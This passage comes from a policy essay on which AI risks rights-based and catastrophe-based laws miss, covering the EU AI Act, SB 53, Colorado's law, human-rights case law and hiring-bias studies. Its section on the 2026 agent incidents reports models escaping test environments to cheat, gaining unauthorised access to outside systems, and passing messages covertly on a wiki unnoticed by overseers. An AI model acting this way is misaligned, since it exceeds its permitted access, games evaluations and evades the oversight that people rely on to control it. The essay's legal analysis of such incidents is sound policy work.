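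The economist Martin Weitzman applied this kind of reasoning to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists are unsure how much the planet will warm and how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the width of the range makes the tail fatter. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people come closer to losing everything. Under these assumptions, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". An analyst can get a finite answer by ignoring outcomes beyond some point, but the answer depends heavily on the point chosen.

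William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under restrictive assumptions. For example, the expected loss is finite if people would give up only a limited amount to avoid even the worst outcome. This is a good answer to the infinite result, but it is less effective against Weitzman's more modest point that a cost-benefit analysis can be badly wrong if it considers only the likely outcomes. Expected deaths from AI are finite, since no disaster can kill more people than exist, but most of them could still come from scenarios that no one has observed.

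### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Nobody has measured the one-in-10,000 chance in the example. If the true chance were one in 100, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year. At one in a million, it would be 10. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so their estimates are opinions that only look precise.

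Surveys give some support to this objection. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Other participants estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

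The usual reply is that governments have to judge the probability anyway, because doing nothing is sensible only if the probability is low enough. A regulator may also need only a rough estimate. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would reduce the chance of the $100 trillion accident by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the original chance is at least one in 100,000 a year, so a regulator who thinks the chance is between one in 100 and one in 50,000 doesn't need a more precise estimate.

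But the one-tenth reduction is also a guess, and similar arithmetic could justify almost any rule if somebody imagined a large enough disaster. The reply therefore works best for cheap measures that produce better evidence, and SB 53 is largely such a measure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way out because the law makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later.

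### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Developers often estimate a model's training computation with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

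Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate how much computation a model will use before training begins. A high threshold also spares small companies and universities, which can't afford that much computation. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well.

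Better training methods are one reason the link between training computation and capability changes. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, after a little over two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computation, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training total.

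A specialized model can be risky even if its training uses far less computation than the threshold in California's SB 53. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of the threshold. Even a much larger version might not count under SB 53, because the act covers only models designed for general use.

California's legislators accepted that the threshold might go out of date. SB 53 states that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But only the legislature can change the definition. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold if other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users, shows that it is as capable as models above it.

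### What companies' safety frameworks contain

A catastrophe-based law uses computation only to determine which developers it covers. SB 53 requires each large developer to follow its own safety framework, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, also requires companies to submit one. The protection these rules provide therefore depends heavily on what companies write in their frameworks.

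*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Anthropic scored highest overall (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion.

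| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The frameworks were weak in areas that matter for tail risks. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of danger not already on its list. None published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, so outsiders could not attempt the expected-loss calculation above. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. On loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

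Companies with low scores may still manage risk well. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks promise, so a careful company that writes little would score below a careless one that promises a lot. They describe their standard as aspirational and acknowledge that scoring took judgment. Another project, AI Lab Watch, rated Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Some of the scores are also out of date because companies keep revising these documents. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

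Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework, for example, set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, left them out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies twice a year, has also warned that many are quietly retreating from safety commitments, KQED reported.

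SB 53 may even reward vague promises, because companies that make fewer specific commitments are less likely to violate them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the act requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". AEI's report defends this flexibility, arguing that the law should start by requiring transparency when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

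California may soon rely less on companies' own plans. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature has not yet enacted any of these proposals.

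## Which catastrophic and loss-of-control risks does a rights-based law miss?

The EU AI Act contains both rights-based and catastrophe-based rules. So the gaps in a rights-based law are clearest if we set aside the Act's duties on systemic risk and look only at the GDPR and the Act's bans and high-risk list.

Suppose a company is testing a new model on its own computers. The model can write software, use the internet and work for days without supervision. It might escape the company's control or help someone make a pathogen, but so far it has not been used to rank job applicants or refuse loans.

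### No victim in advance

Consider again an accident that has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill a million people. If everyone on earth is equally exposed, the danger to each person is tiny:

annual risk to one person = 1/10,000 × 1,000,000/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million

The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but each person's risk is roughly a fifth of an American's annual risk of dying from a lightning strike. A court would hardly call that an infringement of anybody's rights. The firefighters who challenged the American asbestos rule had twice the usual rate of a deadly cancer, and the judges still found their claim too speculative.

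Voters may not demand protection from the catastrophic risks that a rights-based law misses. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener argues that rare catastrophes are neglected partly because of the availability heuristic and partly because lawsuits are a weak deterrent against very large disasters. He adds that people feel strongly about one identified victim but grow numb as the number of victims rises. He also notes that the public often worries more than experts about familiar risks but less than experts about rare catastrophes.

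The legal scholar Noam Kolt applied a similar argument to AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He argued that the proposed AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights mainly targeted immediate harms such as biased lending, and that companies would not address the larger risks voluntarily because they would not bear most of the harm. Kolt's "black swans" include damage to political institutions as well as mass deaths. His criticism of the AI Act is partly out of date because legislators later added the rules on systemic risk, but it still applies to the Act's high-risk list.

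### Uses that nobody intended

The intended purpose of a general coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) is not on the high-risk list, so the high-risk duties would not apply to it however capable it became. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas.

Providers of systems already on the list must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. That covers a manager who trusts a ranking too much. It fits loss of control badly, because nobody is using a model that has escaped its developer. This is a blind spot, because even a regulator with unlimited staff could not interpret the list to cover such a model.

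### Duties that begin at sale

National market surveillance authorities check AI systems after companies have put them on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This works for most products, since a faulty kettle in a laboratory endangers only the people there. It works less well for a model that can reach the internet during a test, because the model could harm people outside the laboratory before these authorities check it.

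EU lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem in biology. A 2009 directive regulates laboratory work on genetically modified microorganisms, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. It sorts the work into four classes by risk, with stricter containment for each higher class, and laboratories need official consent before starting the most dangerous work. The AI Act has no equivalent system of containment classes and permits.

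### Remedies that come after harm

Complaints and lawsuits work best against harms that recur. If one rejected applicant wins her case, the employer can change its software before the next round of hiring. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. Wiener considers this inability to learn from experience a better reason for precaution than scientific uncertainty.

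Compensation may also be hard to get. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori points out that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that it lost control of a product against its will. If courts accepted that defense for an escaped model without asking what the developer had done to contain it, developers would have little reason to improve containment.

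### Balancing a certain cost against a remote danger

Suppose a regulator orders a company to delay its model for a year because the model might escape. The company would certainly lose revenue, while the delay would only slightly reduce an already small probability of escape. A judge applying a proportionality test might find the burden excessive.

EU courts have given regulators more room to act than this suggests. In 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines. Pfizer, its only producer, sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court upheld the ban, ruling that authorities may act before a risk is fully proven, but not when it is purely hypothetical.

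Balancing is a smaller obstacle than the other features of rights-based law. It mainly blocks action against dangers for which there is no evidence yet, and a regulator with good test results could probably meet the *Pfizer* standard. The provider's own risk assessment may be a bigger problem, because a provider may give little weight to an event that has never happened.

### The 2026 agent incidents

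In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on the test. Days later Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September Google reported a similar incident that also affected three companies.

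OpenAI's agents had also spent two months writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had noticed.

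None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show which laws cover a small loss of control. A regulator would want that kind of warning before a large one.

Rights-based rules barely covered these incidents. Nobody could have named the victims beforehand, and they were mainly organizations, whereas the GDPR protects people. If the models reached personal data, the GDPR would apply, but many of its duties would fall on the organization that held the data. The high-risk rules would not have helped even if they had been in force, because breaking out of a test is not an intended use. The organizations whose systems the models entered can sue for damages, but in the wiki case nobody has shown any measurable damage. The incidents provide little evidence about balancing, since no regulator had tried to restrict the tests.

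American catastrophe-based laws also appear to miss the events on the wiki. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover them. The only other law that might apply is the AI Act, through its systemic-risk part, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

### Does the AI Act reach models in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The European Commission also says in its public answers about the Act that research and prototyping before release are not subject to it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exclusion plainly covers the 2026 tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent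 as one a company has put into service.

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exclusion. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The comparison also supports the opposing view, because EU lawmakers wrote a separate directive for biological laboratories and could have done the same for AI.

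The Commission also made a broader argument to Soares, that developers' duties on systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Parts of the Act support this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk, and it may learn this before release. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when companies use them only internally. But a recital explains a law and cannot override one of its articles.

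The Act may also not cover a model while only its developer is using it. Companies often use a new model to work on their own software months before customers can buy it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system, whether inside or outside the company. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system, but only if that use is in the EU and for the system's intended purpose, so a laboratory in California could dispute that the Act applies. Apollo Research answers that it may still apply if people in the EU use the system's output.

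The answer may differ from model to model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model it had never released. Scannell has the better argument about that model, because the exclusion has no exception for accidents. It does have an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which an escape is not. The Commission has a stronger case where a developer has already released the model it is testing, or later releases a model after assessing its risks badly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

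If Scannell is right, the AI Act does not cover dangerous models that a company never sells, despite its rules on systemic risk. The Commission's reading would cover them, leaving enforcement as the remaining problem. No court has decided the question.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to correct problems. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that 38 more people would join to monitor AI companies. But those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the office did not have them all when its powers began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI urged the office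 to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents too. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its 60-member scientific panel to discuss incidents of loss of control.

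Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc wrote that the Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Accounts differ on how quickly officials learned of the incidents. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog. Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. Both accounts could be true, because Benifei sits in the Parliament and the officials did not say how much notice they had received.

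The wiki incident and another in May are better evidence for Benifei's worry. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI did report the wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when.

The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that there is no clear deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing such harm. This is a problem for preventing loss of control, because the most useful warnings come before anyone is harmed.

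### Can the right to life reach catastrophes?

Besides the AI Act and the GDPR, Europe has the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life in Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that this right requires governments to protect people from some dangers as well as refrain from killing them. If that duty covers catastrophic risks from AI, European rights law as a whole misses fewer of those risks than the AI Act and the GDPR do on their own.

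The leading case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerns a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane was building up there and could explode. Two years later it did, causing a landslide that buried nearby slum dwellings and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living there and had not taken the necessary measures. It also held that governments must regulate dangerous activities in advance, including their licensing, operation and supervision, and must inform the public about the risks.

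This answers several of the objections to rights-based law. The duty applies before anyone dies, does not depend on a sale, and covers private companies' activities that the government should regulate. Officials do not need to know exactly who will die, as long as they can tell that people are in danger.

Later judgments extended the duty. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied it to mudslides, but gave governments more leeway over natural hazards and warned against placing impossible burdens on them. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, in an area of about 2.9 million people. The Court did not require residents to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. It held that Italy had to act even without scientific certainty about the effects on each person, because the general danger had long been known.

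But officials in all these cases had evidence of the hazard. Experts had measured the methane, mudslides had hit the Russian town before, and Italian parliamentary inquiries had documented the waste. The test of what officials "ought to have known" is difficult to apply to an unprecedented danger, and none of these cases involved one.

The duty probably extends furthest to AI-assisted biological attacks. Governments already know that pathogens can kill large numbers of people, so a court would mainly need evidence that a model makes an attack easier. The case for extending the duty to loss of control is weaker. Governments can no longer claim complete ignorance, since the AI Act's recitals mention the risk and the Commission has investigated incidents. But unauthorised access to a software platform is poor evidence of a real and immediate risk to life. A court might require inexpensive measures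 such as incident reporting and independent tests, but would be much less likely to require a halt to development. A government could also argue that it had already done what was reasonable by adopting the AI Act.

Suing before a disaster happened would also be difficult. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court found that Switzerland's climate policy violated the right to private and family life. It rejected the claims of four individual women because climate change did not affect them severely enough, but allowed their association to sue. The Court allowed this partly because of the special features of climate change, so an association worried about AI might not be allowed to sue. The Convention also binds governments rather than companies, and the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is not a party to it.

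The UN Human Rights Committee went further in *General Comment No. 36* (2018), stating that a government can violate the right to life by failing to address a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. This fits a near miss better than *Öneryıldız* does, but the committee's comments do not bind governments, and it has not applied this one to an escaped AI model. It would be even harder to apply the duty to a gradual loss of control, with no single incident to put officials on notice.

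## Which rights violations does a catastrophe-based law miss?

The Dutch and Australian governments have violated rights with automated welfare systems on a scale that many people would call catastrophic. The two scandals harmed hundreds of thousands of people and cost well over a billion dollars. Official inquiries documented both in detail, so they are a good test of which harms count under California's SB 53.

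### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority, which runs the program, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It could make a family repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

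In 2013 the tax authority began using a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff did not learn why an application had scored highly. The model was only part of the cause of the harm, since the harsh repayment rules predated it and Dutch courts upheld them until 2019.

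A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, for a total of at least €1.2 billion before any further compensation.

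### Australia's Robodebt

Australians on welfare had to report their income every two weeks. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the reported figures, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains. Where the two differed, the software automatically raised a debt.

Consider a student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She truthfully reported no income while she was unemployed, but the software assumed otherwise:

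assumed income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 every two weeks

It then billed her for benefits to which she had been entitled.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Information Age gives a higher count of 526,000 people who received debt notices.

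The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. A year later the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion and cancelled every debt based on averaging. An official inquiry, the Royal Commission, found that the government had continued the scheme for years despite heavy public criticism. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Witnesses also described officials ignoring advice about its legality, so the harm was foreseeable.

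### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

A foreseeable risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if it meets every condition in the law's definition. Either deaths and injuries or property loss can satisfy the condition on the size of the harm.

| Condition | Dutch scandal | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fails: a small risk-scoring model | Fails: division by 26 |
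| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Not shown | Not shown |
| Or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Arguably met, going by the compensation | Arguably met by the debts demanded (about US$1.2 billion), but not by the money collected (about US$500 million) |
| A single incident | Fails: thousands of decisions over many years | Probably fails, for the same reason |
| A listed kind of event | Fails: no weapon, cyberattack, listed crime or escape from control | Probably fails |

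Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links Robodebt to a number of suicides. Nobody has established how many there were, and deaths spread over several years would be hard to describe as a single incident.

The frontier-model condition is the easiest to meet, because an agency could run a similar scheme on a frontier model today. A lawyer might also argue that one faulty formula is a single incident, however many letters it produces. The scheme would still have to fit the list of events. The closest entry covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense, if a person did it. Robodebt demanded money on the basis of false claims, often without an official checking them. But theft by false pretense requires an intent to defraud, which is hard to attribute to a formula, and senior officials supervised the scheme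 as a whole.

Both scandals therefore fall into a blind spot, and lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to one would make no difference.

### Measured bias in language models

Employers can now use a language model to do what the recruitment firm's ranking software did in the earlier example. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models as recruiters. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

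The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 of these and only the Black applicant in 443:

racial gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The researchers based their design on a field experiment in which distinctively Black names lowered human employers' contact rate by the same amount, 2.1 points. But of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favored women over men, in one case by 5.8 points.

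In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that all five AI models they tested estimated higher average salaries for male versions of résumés than for female versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, changing the name, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive phrases but not the work history, education or skills. Some of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

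These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could recommend more women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. Both studies are simulations that used mostly small or older models, and neither measured how real employers use the answers. Gao and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models use. Still, their results suggest bias can change direction from one model to the next, so an employer who tested last year's model can't assume the result holds for this year's.

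GPT-4o mini, one of the models in the salary study, estimated $899 more on average for the male version of a résumé. If employers followed its estimates for 1.2 million women, those women would together earn over $1 billion less a year. SB 53 still wouldn't cover the loss, because it would result from many separate hiring decisions, wages not yet earned are probably not property, and unequal pay is not a listed event.

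This is also a clear case of a diffuse rights violation. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated both applicants alike in 94% of pairs, so a rejected applicant could not tell whether her name had mattered.

### The case for a narrow law

A defender of SB 53 can reply that the legislature left these harms out because other laws cover them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the act applies the same test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

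Adding discrimination to SB 53 would also put the duty on the wrong companies. The act regulates a few frontier developers, but thousands of employers and software firms decide how to use a model in hiring. The officials who receive reports of escaped models may not have expertise in employment law.

California has regulated hiring software separately. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have stated that employers may not discriminate through automated systems and have required them to keep the relevant records for four years. Privacy rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 will also give people a right to opt out of some automated decisions or to appeal to a person. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), these rules apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. They also exempt some hiring tools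 from the opt-out if the tools work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

I find this defense persuasive as an account of how to divide the work between laws. But it depends on the other laws being in force and being enforced, and both have become less certain in the United States since 2024.

### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, to manage the risk, and to assess the impact of their systems. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

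Elon Musk's company xAI sued before the act took effect. The Justice Department then asked to join the case, arguing that a duty to prevent unintended disparities violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In April 2026 Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. In May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), would give the applicant with the five-year career break some rights if the supermarket were in Colorado. From January 2027, the supermarket would have to disclose that software influences its decisions, though a prominent public notice would be enough. If it rejected her, it would have to explain the software's role within 30 days. She could correct factual errors, but her career break is not an error. She could also ask for a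 person to reconsider, but the supermarket would have to offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act does not require anyone to check whether the software marks down women in general. Somebody would have to compare many decisions to see such a pattern, so a notice about one decision can't reveal it, though the impact assessments in the old law might have.

The new act preserves discrimination lawsuits under existing state law. An employer cannot use the software as an excuse, a developer can be liable for its share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination. But the act might not cover a system like the Dutch one. It applies to decisions about public benefits but exempts activities related to fraud prevention technology. It also regulates those "doing business in Colorado", which may leave out state agencies.

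Early enforcement looks weak. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the state's law department, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants at least a year's delay after the final rules. EPIC, a privacy group, has asked for stronger rules.

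The April court order may delay enforcement further because it also covers any replacement law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request an injunction. The attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request. If Colorado adopts its rules on the deadline of 1 January 2027, xAI could wait until 29 January to file, and violations in at least the law's first weeks would go unpunished.

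### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Even if Colorado's law were stronger, most American workers would still depend on federal law. The career-break penalty is an example of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. Workers can challenge such a rule without proving that the employer meant to discriminate, and the employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

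Under a rough test in federal guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a model advances 50% of white applicants and 47.9% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.96, which passes. If the model instead advances 8% and 5.9%, the ratio is 0.74, which fails, although the gap is 2.1 percentage points in both cases. The test is therefore a poor guide to small gaps in programs that process millions of applications, but it at least gives employers a reason to track selection rates by group.

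In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that employers' selection procedures should be presumed job-related. According to Mondaq, the opinion would make an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". Under that standard the supermarket would probably win, since it is plausible that people who took long breaks are less reliable. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that Supreme Court precedent supports disparate-impact claims and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

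The federal government's personnel office removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House its proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The withdrawal was officially scheduled to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

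None of this repeals Title VII, which only Congress can do. The EEOC still sues employers, and the law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive lawsuits in the year to September 2026. But the agency's enforcement plan prioritizes disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. Using a model that marks down applicants because of their names might count as disparate treatment, but it is unclear whose intent would matter if nobody at the company wanted that result.

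Private lawsuits and state enforcement address some of the rights violations that a catastrophe-based law misses. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, over automated lending decisions that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Such state action may become harder because the Trump administration is targeting state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

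### When the omission leaves people unprotected

The gap in SB 53 causes little harm when the victim knows what happened and another law gives someone the power and a reason to act. If a manager sets hiring software to reject everyone over 50, the setting is evidence of intent, and the EEOC still pursues intentional discrimination.

People who lose public benefits are in a weaker position. The US Constitution requires government agencies to provide due process whatever software they use, but courts may take years to enforce it. Between 2013 and 2015, a program at Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal also violated existing laws, and both continued for years.

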